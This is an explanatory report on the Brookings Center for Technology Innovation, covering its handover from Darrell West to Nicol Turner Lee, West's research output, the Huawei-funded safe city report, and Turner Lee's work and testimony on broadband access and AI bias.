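# The Brookings Center for Technology Innovation: From Darrell West to Nicol Turner Lee

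## The center, its two directors and the 2020 handover

The Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) is a research center at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its scholars study public policy on technology, from broadband and online privacy to digital health care and artificial intelligence. The center has had two directors since its founding in June 2010. Darrell West, a political scientist, ran it for ten years, and Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist, took over on July 1, 2020. Turner Lee had spent most of her career studying which Americans get to use the internet, so her appointment looks like a turn in the center's work toward equity and civil rights, though whether it was one depends partly on how much a Brookings director can change and what the center was already doing.

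### Where the center sits

Brookings is a nonprofit that studies public policy and publishes recommendations for lawmakers, officials and the press. According to Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*, it took its present form in 1927, when an institute for research on government merged with an economics institute and a graduate school. Brookings' job posting *Senior Vice President of Research* (2025) lists an annual budget of around $100 million, more than 400 staff and about 100 scholars. The scholars work in five research programs, each under a vice president, and the programs contain 16 centers in total.

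CTI belongs to the Governance Studies program, which mostly studies American political institutions such as Congress, the presidency, elections and the courts. Brookings lists two other centers in the program, one on education policy and one on public management. Brookings launched CTI on June 25, 2010, with West as founding director and an agenda running from broadband investment to virtual education (Brookings, 2010). It planned to staff the center partly with senior fellows already employed by Governance Studies and to draw on technology projects elsewhere in the institution.

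The center still has something of that character. Brookings' roster, *Meet our experts*, lists several of its scholars as nonresident senior fellows, who are affiliated with Brookings but work mainly elsewhere. The director of such a center coordinates colleagues but has limited control over what they write.

### What a director does

At Brookings, "senior fellow" is a research rank and "director" is an administrative job, and one person often holds both. Brookings' *Fellow/Senior Fellow, China Center* (2025), an advertisement for a post in another program, illustrates the research role. Fellows at either level do original research, publish books and shorter pieces, speak to the press, organize events and help raise money. Candidates for senior fellow typically need two of the following: a doctorate or similar degree, several years of high-level experience in the field, and a long publication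 record that includes at least one book written alone.

The director's work is mostly management. Brookings' job posting *Senior Fellow and Director, Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technology Initiative* (2024) listed the role as 80 percent directing and 20 percent research. Directing meant setting a strategy, courting donors, overseeing the budget and persuading scholars across Brookings to work together. That initiative spans the whole institution and its director reports to the president, so the 80/20 split may not hold at a center like CTI, but the duties are probably similar. The "Senior Fellow and Director" of the education center in Governance Studies, for example, supervises a research assistant.

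Brookings can appoint or remove a center's director without changing that person's research rank. It did so at that same education center when it made William Galston, already a senior fellow, the interim director, according to Brookings' *New leadership at the Brown Center*. A scholar who stops directing a center may still work there.

The vice president of Governance Studies ranks above the program's center directors. Brookings' *Vice President and Director, Governance Studies* (2024) describes a job managing the entire program, including its strategy, fundraising and recruitment of scholars. The vice president also sits on the executive team that sets priorities for Brookings as a whole. Advertised pay rose with rank, from $186,000 to $225,000 for the senior fellow in the China Center, to $232,000 to $305,000 for the director of the AI initiative, and $325,000 to $405,000 for the vice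 president.

### Darrell West

West studied elections before he turned to technology policy. He spent a year as a research fellow at Brookings, earned his doctorate in political science at Indiana University in 1981, and taught briefly at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Curriculum Vita* (West, 2017), he started at Brown University in 1982. He stayed until 2008, chaired the political science department for five years, and directed Brown's Taubman Center for Public Policy from 2000. His early books were about campaign advertising, money in politics and the news media. He also studied how governments use the internet, and his book on the subject, *Digital Government* (2005), won a prize from the American Political Science Association.

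The Taubman Center's budget grew from $400,000 to $1.5 million during West's eight years there, according to the release in which Brookings announced his appointment in 2008. West told The Brown Daily Herald, Brown's student newspaper, that he had not been looking for a job and that Brookings had approached him. According to the newspaper's *U. looking in-house for West's replacement* (2008), his new job was to oversee Governance Studies and encourage its 30 scholars to find ideas for improving American government. The newspaper called Brookings a liberal think tank, although Brookings calls itself nonpartisan.

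West became vice president of Governance Studies on July 1, 2008. Two years later he also became director of the new technology center, and in 2013 he was given an endowed research position, the Douglas Dillon Chair. He held both the directorship and the post that supervised it throughout the center's first decade. Brookings' *Fellow, Center for Technology and Innovation* (2013), which invited applications to join CTI, placed the new fellow under the supervision of the vice president of Governance Studies. It did not mention a center director, which was unnecessary because West held both jobs.

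### Nicol Turner Lee

In Turner Lee's field, the *digital divide* is the gap between people who have internet access and devices and can use them, and people who do not or cannot. A rural home may have no fast connection available, while a city family may have one available but be unable to pay the monthly bill, own no computer, or not know how to use one. *Digital equity* is the aim of closing that gap, so that everyone has the access, devices and skills needed to take part in society online.

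*Algorithmic bias* is a different problem, in which an automated system systematically treats some groups of people worse than others. For instance, a program that screens job applications might mark down people from certain neighborhoods. Better broadband would not fix this, because the harm comes from how the program sorts people.

Turner Lee studied sociology at Colgate University and then at Northwestern, where she wrote her doctoral dissertation on the Black middle class and its fading collective memory of the civil rights movement. As a graduate student, she did field research on voluntary associations in low-income neighborhoods. In 1999 she founded the Neighborhood Technology Resource Center in Chicago, which provided computers and training in affordable housing, libraries, park buildings and churches.

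In a CV from December 2016, Turner-Lee, who then spelled her name with a hyphen, reported that this work covered four sites and more than 300 computer workstations and served over 2,000 people a year. She also led the center's work under a $4 million Chicago Housing Authority grant to train residents who were moving into new mixed-income developments after the city's public housing was torn down. More than 1,000 public housing residents took computer training, and nearly 200 went on to jobs and computer certifications. These figures are her own, but few think tank scholars have this kind of practical experience.

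She remained board chair in Chicago until 2009. For the last six of those years, she also worked for One Economy, a nonprofit that brought broadband and computers into low-income homes. It produced online information for the people it connected and employed teenagers and young adults, called Digital Connectors, to help their neighbors use the technology. Turner Lee was its senior vice president for external affairs and managed a $5 million local budget and relations with donors and government.

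She moved into national policy in 2009 at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a Washington think tank concerned with Black Americans. As the first director of its Media and Technology Institute, she led a national study of broadband adoption among minorities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, cited the study in its 2010 National Broadband Plan. She then spent about a year running the National Association for Multi-ethnicity in Communications, which promotes diversity in the cable industry and had 2,300 members at the time.

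From 2013, Turner Lee was vice president and chief research and policy officer of the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council (MMTC), a civil rights nonprofit in communications policy. She oversaw research, edited the council's filings to Congress and federal agencies, and led its outreach to members of Congress. Her publications from those years are mostly about broadband and who can afford it. In 2015, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published one about discrimination through data collected by connected devices, so her interest in unfair automated systems began before she joined Brookings.

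The two directors' careers hardly overlap. West had been a professor and then a research manager, while Turner Lee had run services, raised money for them and argued in Washington for policies on behalf of particular communities.

### Arrival at Brookings

Turner Lee's CV lists November 2016 as both the month she left MMTC and the month she became a fellow at CTI. Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation welcomes Dr. Nicol Turner-Lee* also states that she came to the center from MMTC, and West wrote in 2020 that she had been a fellow since 2016. An arrival date of 2018 does not fit these records.

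In its 2016 welcome notice, Brookings described Turner Lee's task as research on policies for more equitable access to technology across the United States. West, then both director of the center and head of the program, said he was pleased that she had picked Brookings as the place to keep working for "equity" in technology and the media. Equity was therefore part of CTI's work under West, and anything the center published on the subject between then and the summer of 2020 belongs to his time as director, even where Turner Lee wrote it. A simple comparison of the center before and after July 2020 would miss this.

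### The announcement of June 2020

In 2020, Brookings promoted Turner Lee to senior fellow and made her director. Brookings (2020) announced the directorship in a short piece titled *Nicol Turner Lee named as new director of the Brookings Center for Technology Innovation*. McBeath (2020) listed it on June 25 in the daily digest of the Benton Institute, a foundation that follows broadband policy, so it was published at least six days before she started.

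West wrote the piece in the first person. He introduced his successor as a specialist in equitable access to digital technology and named telemedicine, broadband infrastructure, digital education and racial bias in AI among her research topics. He said she was finishing a book on digital access. He praised her energy and her imagination about the future of technology, in a field he admitted was often dry. The rest mostly lists her credentials, including a seat on an FCC advisory committee on diversity and the chair of TPRC, a long-running conference on telecommunications policy.

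West gave no reason for the change, but the omission has little significance because Brookings has explained some changes of director and not others. When Carol Graham stopped running Governance Studies, Brookings (2004) explained that she wanted to return to her research. When West replaced Pietro Nivola in the same post four years later, Brookings said only that Nivola would stay on as a senior fellow. The 2020 announcement is equally consistent with West wanting more time to write, Brookings wanting a center director with a single job, or Turner Lee having earned the post.

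West was much more exact about what he was keeping. He would remain a senior fellow in CTI, the holder of the Douglas Dillon Chair and the vice president of Governance Studies. The only title he gave up, director of CTI, was junior to the vice presidency. Turner Lee now directed the center where West was a senior fellow, within the program he still headed. The handover put the two jobs in different hands for the first time, but West kept authority over the center's place in the program, its money and its hiring. While he was vice president, a change in CTI's direction would have needed at least his tolerance. Given how he had welcomed Turner Lee in 2016, there is little reason to think he would have withheld it.

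In the announcement, John Allen, then the president of Brookings, tied the appointment to Turner Lee's record on "digital equity and inclusion for historically disadvantaged populations" and said he looked forward to her impact as director. Turner Lee instead described the director's job, in terms close to those Brookings uses in its job postings. She wanted to raise the profile of the center's scholars and help policymakers who needed guidance on legislation, regulation and civil society. In the remarks West quoted, she did not mention equity, race or the digital divide. Neither she nor Allen announced a new project, budget or change in the center's research areas.

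An announcement like this is good evidence for dates and titles, which Brookings could easily get right, and fair evidence of what the people involved wanted to say publicly. Its praise is weak evidence, because institutions routinely praise new directors. It was also written before Turner Lee began the job, so it is no evidence of what she did in it. The piece carries Brookings's standing notice that each of its publications represents only its author's views. That rule also limits any director. Turner Lee could raise money for a subject, invite people to write about it and write about it herself, but the center's other scholars would still reach their own conclusions.

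### The two of them since

West has since given up the vice presidency. Ballotpedia listed Camille Busette in the post as of July 2025. Molly Reynolds, a scholar of Congress, took it over on an interim basis in August 2025 and permanently that November, according to her CV (Reynolds, 2026). Turner Lee is still listed as director of CTI and a senior fellow in Governance Studies on the center's page, which has items as recent as November 23, 2026. The page lists West as a senior fellow. He and Turner Lee edit the center's blog, TechTank, together.

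## What mission statements and West's publications show

CTI's stated purpose has barely changed since it opened. In June 2010, Brookings gave the new center six areas of study: broadband and other digital infrastructure, innovation in government, the law and security of personal data, online and social media, technology in health care, and online teaching. The reasoning was economic. Strobe Talbott, then president of Brookings, tied the center to "growth through innovation," which he called one of the institution's top priorities. None of the six areas concerned discrimination or who could afford the technology.

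The center's current "about" page, which names Turner Lee as director, lists ten areas: digital infrastructure, the mobile economy, e-governance, digital media, technology transfer, research and development, responsible innovation, digital medicine, financial inclusion and connected learning. Five of the original six areas remain under similar names. Privacy and cybersecurity no longer have a heading, and only patient privacy remains, as an item under digital medicine. There is no heading for AI, civil rights or racial equity. The closest topics to Turner Lee's field are an item on broadband adoption (whether people sign up for service) and the heading on financial inclusion, which covers digital banking and payments.

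Most of this text is probably older than Turner Lee's directorship, so it is not good evidence that she changed nothing. The mission sentence at the top of the page is nearly identical to one that Brookings printed in October 2017, when West was director, in *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation* (West and Bernstein, 2017). The page also has entries for electronic textbooks, news aggregation and "m-health" (health care by mobile phone), and it describes TechTank only as a blog, although it is now also a podcast. Brookings seems to have put the new director's name into an old text and left most of the rest unchanged.

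The page has no AI heading, although West alone has written more than a dozen pieces on AI for Brookings since July 2020. That omission is the best reason not to treat the page as a guide to the center's work, since it could also omit work on civil rights. The page does show that Brookings has not rewritten the center's public mission to match a new agenda, even though adding Turner Lee's name was an obvious occasion to do so.

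### West's publications, counted

West's publications are a better record of what he worked on than the mission statements are. His own dated list, *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, runs from September 2009 to January 2026 and has 124 entries. Six are translations and one is a revised edition. Of the other 117, 60 date from before July 1, 2020, and 57 from after it.

The table below assigns each of these publications one subject, based only on its title. Titles that name AI, chatbots, robots, automation, self-driving vehicles or data centers count as AI, even if they also mention elections or jobs. Of the remaining titles, those on elections, presidents, political conflict, democracy or false information count as politics. The next category, "access", covers titles about bringing technology or financial services to people who are poor or lack them. Health and education follow, and all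 other titles are listed as "other".

| Subject of the title | Before July 2020 | Since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and automation | 5 | 16 |
| Politics, democracy and disinformation | 12 | 21 |
| Access | 5 | 0 |
| Health and education | 16 | 2 |
| Other | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 57 |

A few titles could fit another category. For example, West's 2019 piece on protecting people from facial recognition software is about AI, but it counts as "other" because AI is not mentioned in its title. Reclassifying a handful of such titles would not change the pattern.

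AI and politics together account for 17 of West's 60 titles from before the handover and 37 of the 57 after it. The handover cannot explain this shift, which began earlier. Between January 2018 and June 2020, West's last two and a half years as director, 11 of his 13 titles were about AI or politics. Ten of the 12 pre-handover titles on politics date from December 2016 or later, starting with one on scenarios for the Trump presidency. His earlier interest was the mobile phone, and the word "mobile" appears in ten titles up to March 2015 and in none after that.

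West wrote about access well before Turner Lee ran the center. He covered mobile communications and poverty in 2013, internet access in the developing world in 2015, and financial inclusion in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Four of these five titles predate her arrival at Brookings in November 2016. When the titles mention a place, it is the developing world or the globe, whereas Turner Lee wrote mostly about the United States. No title in either period mentions race, civil rights or discrimination.

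Access disappears from West's titles after 2017, about three years before he gave up the directorship. He may have left the subject to a new colleague who specialized in it, or he may have moved on to Trump and AI, as many others in Washington did.

The count is limited because it covers one scholar, who for much of the time also ran a program on American political institutions, so the politics titles partly reflect his other job. Sorting papers by title also misses some of their content. The January 2026 report on data centers, for example, counts as AI but includes a passage on home broadband. West also wrote the later titles at almost twice the yearly rate of the earlier ones, though many of the later ones look like short commentaries rather than full reports.

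Much of West's recent work is about false information. In the eight weeks around the 2024 election, he published five pieces on disinformation or foreign influence, including one on hurricane rumors and another on the popularity of assassination theories. In a 2021 article, he and William Gale asked whether the United States is headed for another civil war, and West has written twice on federalism as a source of political conflict. His work on AI in government includes pieces on detecting fraud, automating office tasks and using AI responsibly in federal agencies.

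Jobs are the other recurring subject. West's report *What If Robots Take the Jobs?* appeared in 2015, long before ChatGPT. In *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses*, from July 2025, he argues that nobody can forecast AI's effect on employment with much confidence, but that governments should prepare for losses anyway. He draws his remedies from his 2018 book, *The Future of Work*. Brookings' *Future of Work* listing also includes West's July 30, 2026 article on why organizations will need departments for AI and robot relations.

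### Huawei and the safe city report

West's list omits his 2017 report with Dan Bernstein on "safe cities," an industry term for cities that equip their police with cameras, data analysis and fast communications networks. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei gave financial support for the report, according to a note at the front.

West and Bernstein scored 17 cities on 24 indicators, for a maximum of 120 points. Singapore received a perfect score and Abuja, Nigeria, came last with 68. Cities earned points for measures such as video surveillance, police body cameras and predictive analytics. West and Bernstein also recommended that cities build integrated command centers, where police combine voice, video and other data over a broadband network.

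Huawei sells such networks, and the passage on command centers relies on Huawei's material. West and Bernstein praise systems in Lijiang, China, and Nairobi, Kenya, and repeat an estimate from the Lijiang police that accidents fell by 50 percent. They attribute their quotations to "a research report" and to "analysts," so a reader would reasonably assume that independent researchers had examined these systems. But the only link in the passage leads to a Huawei file of customer success stories. Elsewhere, West and Bernstein do name Huawei as the source of figures on digital connectivity and productivity.

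Huawei then used the report for publicity. According to Huawei's *Brookings Institution releases report ranking global cities on public safety innovation* (2017), the launch took place at the company's own Asia Pacific Innovation Day in Kuala Lumpur. Amy Lin, a senior vice president, hoped the report would persuade city authorities to invest in public safety and offered them Huawei's "tailor-made solutions." The release quotes West but does not mention the funding. Brookings' web summary of West and Bernstein's *Benefits and best practices of safe city innovation* does not name Huawei, so readers had to open the full report to find the disclosure.

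By January 2019, Brookings was under public scrutiny for six-figure donations from Huawei, according to *The Think-Tank Dilemma* (Funabashi, 2019). Brookings had stated beside the funding notice in 2017 that its work with donors reflects an "absolute commitment to quality, independence, and impact" and that conclusions belong only to the authors. This general policy does not address the sourcing of the Lijiang passage.

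Brookings (2019) does not name Huawei in its list of contributors for the second half of 2018, though some donors on the list are anonymous. Among American technology companies, Google and Microsoft each gave between $100,000 and $249,999 in those six months, and Facebook gave between $25,000 and $49,999.

Using a sponsor's marketing as evidence is a serious flaw, and the center's director did so in a report he wrote. None of this proves that Huawei dictated any conclusion.

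The report also offers evidence of how the center handled equity under West. He and Bernstein acknowledge that many residents consider the police unfair or even discriminatory, and they recommend community engagement to build support. As an example of innovation, they describe software that London police used to score people linked to gangs by their likelihood of committing a violent crime. They do not ask in that passage whether the scores were equally accurate for different groups, which would be an obvious thing for a scholar of algorithmic bias to check. West's later titles on surveillance sound more wary, including one from 2025 on how AI can enable public surveillance.

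### West's position since the handover

Brookings' profile page *Darrell M. West* lists him as the former vice president of Governance Studies but does not date his departure. He left that role sometime between the handover and July 2025.

West still holds the Douglas Dillon Chair. He belongs to both CTI and the Center for Effective Public Management, which are parts of Governance Studies. He also directs a manufacturing initiative that, like his former professorship at Brown, is named after John Hazen White. His profile lists AI, robotics and the future of work as his current research interests. Since 2020 he has published *Turning Point*, on AI policy, with John Allen; *Power Politics*, on Trump and American democracy; and *Lies That Kill*, on disinformation, with Elaine Kamarck.

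West and Turner Lee also moderate TechTank's biweekly podcast, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are important for AI*. West, the center's founding director, no longer holds a post above Turner Lee's, but he is an unusually prominent scholar in her center.

### Reports with Turner Lee

West's list contains three titles he wrote with Turner Lee, all from after the handover. The earliest, from August 2021, is about technology since the September 11, 2001, attacks. The other two are about data centers, the buildings full of computers that store and process data for AI and other online services.

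*The future of data centers* (November 2025) is mostly about how the United States can build more of them. West and Turner Lee describe obstacles including scarce minerals, too few electricians, slow permits and an aging power grid. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and they cite a forecast of between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Some data centers use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day. West and Turner Lee criticize the Trump administration for promoting data centers while taxing imported steel, aluminum and copper and deporting construction workers.

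West and Turner Lee also ask who pays for data centers and who benefits from them. Large data centers often need around 1,500 skilled workers during construction but only about 100 afterward, so they think nearby residents should look for benefits other than jobs. Most data centers are in rich countries or, within the United States, near the coasts. West and Turner Lee fear this will widen the gap between digital "haves" and "have-nots," and they want investment spread to the American interior and to poorer countries. This concern returns to the old theme of access, but it occupies a small part of a long report about national competitiveness.

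The January 2026 sequel, *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers*, focuses much more on local residents. West and Turner Lee propose that companies sign legally binding contracts with the communities where they build. A contract would set out jobs, taxes, water use, noise limits and who pays for electricity. It would be public, with no non-disclosure agreement, and a company that broke it could face fines or a lawsuit. A public website would track whether the company was keeping its promises.

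Existing data center deals vary widely. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated a cap of 20,000 gallons of water a day, clean energy, and strict noise limits. El Paso, Texas, agreed to cut Meta's property taxes by 80 percent for 35 years for a data center that would use an average of 750,000 gallons of water a day at first and employ about 100 people once it opened. West and Turner Lee warn that a tax break can outlast the data center it was granted for. They suggest tying tax breaks to jobs or tax revenue and charging exit fees to companies that leave early.

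Electricity bills are a harder problem because it is difficult to tell how much of an increase data centers cause. West and Turner Lee cite research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that attributes much of the rise between 2019 and 2024 to wires and poles, wildfires, storms and natural gas. They also describe an Ohio rule that requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule gives other customers some protection if a developer overestimates its needs.

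The passage closest to Turner Lee's earlier work is on digital access. It cites her book on people left out of the internet economy and reports that up to 22 percent of Americans lack broadband at home. West and Turner Lee propose that companies support AI training and pay into community funds that could extend broadband to underserved areas, as a developer helped to do around Huntsville, Alabama. None of West's titles since 2017 had been so close to her field, but because both signed the report, it is unclear who contributed which idea.

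The case for these agreements is plausible but mostly untested. Many of the benefits West and Turner Lee list are commitments by companies, and the reports do not compare places that signed agreements with similar places that did not. Both reports disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give Brookings general, unrestricted donations. Binding contracts and exit fees would cost such companies money. But these companies also want to overcome local opposition that could slow construction, and West and Turner Lee present the agreements as a way to do that.

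CTI held a webinar on the proposal on February 17, 2026. West moderated and Turner Lee gave the presentation, according to the transcript, *How Community Benefit Agreements Can Mitigate Public Concerns About Data Centers* (2026). The trade publication Government Technology reported that Mike Turner, a supervisor in Loudoun County, Virginia, called the agreements "absolutely the right direction." The county has more than 200 data centers.

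In July 2026 the two directors wrote together again, this time on employment. In *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development*, Turner Lee and West (2026) consider why people still fear losing their jobs to AI and how technology companies could respond with better data and more training. West had been writing about machines and jobs since 2015, and Turner Lee had run computer training for public housing residents in Chicago long before that.

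## Turner Lee's testimony and book on internet access and civil rights

Turner Lee argues that people without internet access are usually already at a disadvantage because of their race, their income or where they live, and that being offline makes this worse. Employers, schools, doctors and government offices have moved much of their business online. People without access have a harder time finding work, which makes it harder to afford a connection. She therefore wants policy to address cost, devices and skills as well as cables.

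### The adoption study and the 2018 interview

Turner Lee's first national evidence came from a study of minority broadband adoption that she led at the Joint Center. In the 2018 Brookings podcast interview *Who's left out by America's digital divide?*, she called it the first national study of its kind. Her team surveyed African Americans and Latinos in numbers greater than their share of the population, because an ordinary national poll reaches too few people in smaller groups to describe them reliably. Respondents used the internet to email, contact doctors and relatives, and upload pictures, much as the Pew Research Center was finding in its own surveys.

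By 2018, the FCC was defining the digital divide mainly as a shortage of infrastructure. Turner Lee agreed that the shortage was real, having lost her GPS signal while driving her children to camp in rural Virginia. But she also saw a "people issue," because a company can build a network that nearby residents cannot afford. Residents of Washington's Anacostia neighborhood had fewer providers to choose from than downtown offices did. People on prepaid phone plans ran out of data and had to wait for more. Even with data, people who had no way to pay online could not use services like Uber and Amazon.

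Turner Lee described internet access as a right, while acknowledging that some people see it as something Americans may want but do not necessarily need. She answered that people who are offline tend to be poor, elderly or badly served by schools, and that they are shut out of work as employers increasingly expect digital skills. This is a good reason for public spending on access but a weaker argument for a legal right, which would also require deciding who must provide the service and at what price.

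### *Digitally Invisible*

Brookings Press published Turner Lee's book, *Digitally Invisible: How the Internet Is Creating the New Underclass*, in 2024. She had been researching it since at least 2018, when she was partway through a planned tour of ten cities. Her model was *Evicted*, a book that follows a few families as they lose their homes. She told Brookings that she did not have six years to spend with a few families, so she chose policy problems first and then looked for communities that illustrated them. She interviewed residents, shopkeepers and local broadband companies.

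One stop was Staunton, Virginia, a small town about two and a half hours from Washington. Business owners downtown wanted faster service to reach customers elsewhere. Rod Robinson, who had once lived in his car, ran a one-chair barbershop and let children do their homework on its Wi-Fi. Across the railroad tracks, in a neighborhood where Black families had settled after Reconstruction, Turner Lee met the Mulgraves. Joseph Mulgrave and his fiancée had a strategy for making their prepaid data last. He told her that once it ran out, the phone was just a box and he could not use it to look for a job. An older woman at the house thought Facebook was the internet.

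In Hartford, Connecticut, Turner Lee followed up on a report that girls were walking to a McDonald's to do their homework on its Wi-Fi. The restaurant had become so crowded that it limited how many children could work there at once. She met Janice Flemmings, a resident trying to spare local children from having to do this.

These cases explain how people get by without a good connection. Staunton is particularly useful because the shopkeepers and the Mulgraves needed different kinds of help in the same town. The cases cannot show how common such problems are, because Turner Lee found Staunton through a friend and Hartford through an article while looking for examples of problems she had already identified. For the size of the divide, she relies on national figures, such as a May 2023 count of 8.3 million homes and businesses without access to high-speed broadband.

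The finished book covers eight places, beginning with the computer lab Turner Lee ran in the late 1990s. She did most of the fieldwork before the COVID-19 pandemic and added later developments as publication was delayed from 2021 to 2024. She acknowledges that the book has few stories from Indigenous, Asian American and Pacific Islander communities.

Her proposals aim to ensure that no school, community or worker is left offline, according to Brookings' *Will VP Harris close the gaps for the digitally invisible if elected?* (2024). The central proposal, a "Tech New Deal" named after Franklin Roosevelt's programs of the 1930s, would combine private investment in networks with public spending on access, training and jobs. One part would give every schoolchild options for affordable broadband, a device and a mobile hotspot, and would also offer training to parents. Another part is a Digital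 Service Corps, similar to the Digital Connectors at One Economy, whose members would help their own communities get online.

### MMTC and net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A provider may not, for example, slow down one video service and speed up another that has paid for priority. In 2015, the FCC based its rules on Title II of the Communications Act, which Congress had written for telephone companies. Title II gave the agency broad powers over broadband. MMTC, Turner Lee's employer before Brookings, opposed the use of Title II, and journalists asked whether its funders were the reason.

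The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2013 that MMTC had taken in just under $2 million in 2011. About $1.7 million of that came from companies, lobbyists, lawyers and religious broadcasters with interests before the FCC. From 2009 through 2011, opponents of net neutrality, including Verizon and Time Warner, gave the council at least $725,000. The Intercept's *Civil Rights Groups, Funded by Telecoms, Back Donald Trump's Plan*, from February 2017, described a letter MMTC had organized, in which civil rights groups asked Congress to write the rules in place of the FCC. Comcast and AT&T had each paid $100,000 to sponsor MMTC's summit that year.

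David Honig, who ran MMTC in 2013, denied that donations influenced its positions and said it often disagreed with its donors. He argued that strict rules would make it harder for companies to expand broadband in poor minority neighborhoods. MMTC later made this argument in a court brief against the 2015 rules. According to Next TV's *MMTC*, the council supported an open internet but expected Title II to discourage the investment needed to make broadband affordable. It also warned that the rules could widen the digital divide by covering mobile service, on which minority communities rely heavily. Mignon Clyburn, an FCC commissioner who voted for the rules, saw this reliance as a reason to cover mobile service, because these users deserved a connection as good as anyone else's.

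Who paid for MMTC's summit does not determine whether its prediction about investment is right. The donations establish a conflict of interest but do not prove that money changed the council's position. Andrew Schwartzman, a public interest lawyer on its board, told the Center for Public Integrity that he considered Honig "misguided rather than improperly influenced" on some telecom issues.

Neither investigation names Turner Lee. The first appeared in the year she joined MMTC and covers money the organization had received by then. The joint letter came out about three months after she left. The court brief dates from her time as head of research and policy there, but Next TV does not connect her with it.

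Her position was close to MMTC's. In 2017, as the FCC prepared to repeal its net neutrality rules, she called on Congress to settle the question, in an article excerpted on the Benton Institute's *Nicol Turner-Lee* page. She argued that anything the FCC decided would be open to challenge under a later administration. As a compromise, she suggested abandoning Title II as outdated and writing the main rules into law, perhaps with a formal way for consumers to complain. The FCC might also share enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics of the joint letter feared that a Republican Congress would pass something much weaker, and the same objection applies to her plan. Still, she supported the main net neutrality protections and objected to Title II as their legal basis.

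She was also wary of regulating broadband like a public utility. In the 2018 interview, she pointed out that utilities meter what people use, and she cited the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, as a failure of government control. The metering argument is weak, because private phone companies were already rationing the Mulgraves' data. She acknowledged that the conversation might be different in five or six years. In 2021, she told Congress that broadband should be as widely available as water and electricity. This is compatible with her earlier view, because a government can pay to extend a service everywhere without setting its prices.

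Turner Lee proposed a form of *zero rating* for people like the Mulgraves, in which a phone company does not count certain services toward a customer's data limit. Carriers were already advertising this for Netflix and Spotify. She asked why they could not do the same for government websites, so that Joseph Mulgrave could apply for a job without using up his data. Supporters of net neutrality often object to zero rating because it can favor one company's service over a competitor's. Exempting all government sites would mostly avoid that problem, but it would not help with private employers' websites, and most jobs are in the private sector.

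### Six appearances before Congress

As director of CTI, Turner Lee testified at no fewer than six congressional hearings between 2021 and 2025.

| Date | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 29, 2021 | House Ways and Means, trade subcommittee | Infrastructure investment |
| February 9, 2022 | House Select Committee on Economic Disparity and Fairness in Growth | Infrastructure and inclusive growth |
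| May 3, 2022 | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, employment subcommittee | Broadband workforce |
| November 14, 2023 | House Energy and Commerce, communications subcommittee | AI in communications |
| September 17, 2025 | House Oversight, technology subcommittee | Future of AI |
| September 18, 2025 | House Financial Services, digital assets and AI subcommittee | AI in finance |

Testimony is good evidence of what a director argues to lawmakers, but the committees choose the topics and witnesses. The House transcript of the September 17 hearing lists Turner Lee as the "minority witness," which means that the Democrats invited her. She told the select committee in 2022 that she came with "my own opinions," and she testified in her "individual capacity" at both 2025 hearings, so she was not speaking for CTI's other scholars. But she appeared under her title as director and thanked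 Brookings researchers for helping with several of the statements, so the testimony also took some Brookings staff time.

### Broadband, 2021 and 2022

At the first hearing, Turner Lee (2021) presented the Tech New Deal. She asked Congress to treat broadband as infrastructure, alongside power grids and water systems, and to pay for training and adoption as well as construction. She also wanted rural, urban and tribal areas to get a fair share of the new networks. As part of her evidence, she cited Roosevelt's programs, which brought electricity to rural areas and employed millions of people. But, as Representative Jim Clyburn had said on CTI's podcast, those programs were not necessarily fair to people of color, and she wanted the new one to be fair from the beginning.

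Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act that November, with $65 billion for broadband. Turner Lee (2022), in *Building for the Future*, praised the White House and Congress for giving broadband the same priority as roads and water. Her main evidence of need was the pandemic, which had pushed work, school and medical appointments online. She recommended a coherent strategy for spending the money, which she again called a Tech New Deal.

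Three months later, in *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, Turner Lee (2022) asked Congress to have the Labor Department define the skills required for jobs building broadband networks. She also proposed apprenticeships, training through community colleges, and federal money for the Digital Service Corps, whose members would learn on the job for a modest stipend. She argued that training should go first to places that lacked service, so that residents would get jobs as well as internet access.

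She cited a Brookings estimate that the law would directly create 160,000 broadband job-years, a job-year being one job that lasts one year. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst projected about 650,000, counting jobs at suppliers and in the wider economy. Neither figure shows who would get the work. Turner Lee noted that women and people of color were underrepresented in these occupations, so she wanted deliberate efforts to recruit them.

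### From access to AI

AI became the main subject of Turner Lee's testimony in November 2023, though *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (Turner Lee, 2023) began with broadband. She warned that the Affordable Connectivity Program, a $14.2 billion federal fund that helped low-income households pay for internet service, was on course to run out of money by mid-2024. She and her colleague Jack Malamud had suggested refilling it with revenue from radio frequency auctions.

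She then argued that the digital divide and AI are connected. AI systems work poorly for places they have little data on, and neighborhoods with few internet connections produce less data. If a city or company uses such a system to decide where to invest, it may pass over those neighborhoods again. In 2018, she had used "digitally invisible" to describe people without internet access, but she now also applied it to people whose experiences are underrepresented in the data behind advanced computer models.

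Turner Lee supported each half of this argument better than the connection between them. On bias, she cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial facial analysis programs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. She also described the wrongful arrest of a pregnant Black woman in Detroit after a facial recognition error. But she offered no case in which a biased algorithm had kept broadband out of a neighborhood. The Benton Institute's *House Communications Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps* reports the closest example. Courtney Lang, of the technology trade group ITI, suggested using AI to correct the government's maps of who has service. Turner Lee warned that there might not be enough data, a serious problem in rural areas, where map errors could do the most harm.

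Her 2023 recommendations were mostly about AI. She wanted a national privacy law and public notice when cities install new surveillance equipment. Companies and agencies would have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect people's livelihoods. She also proposed a rating for AI systems, modeled on the Energy Star label for appliances, so consumers could judge a system without understanding how it works.

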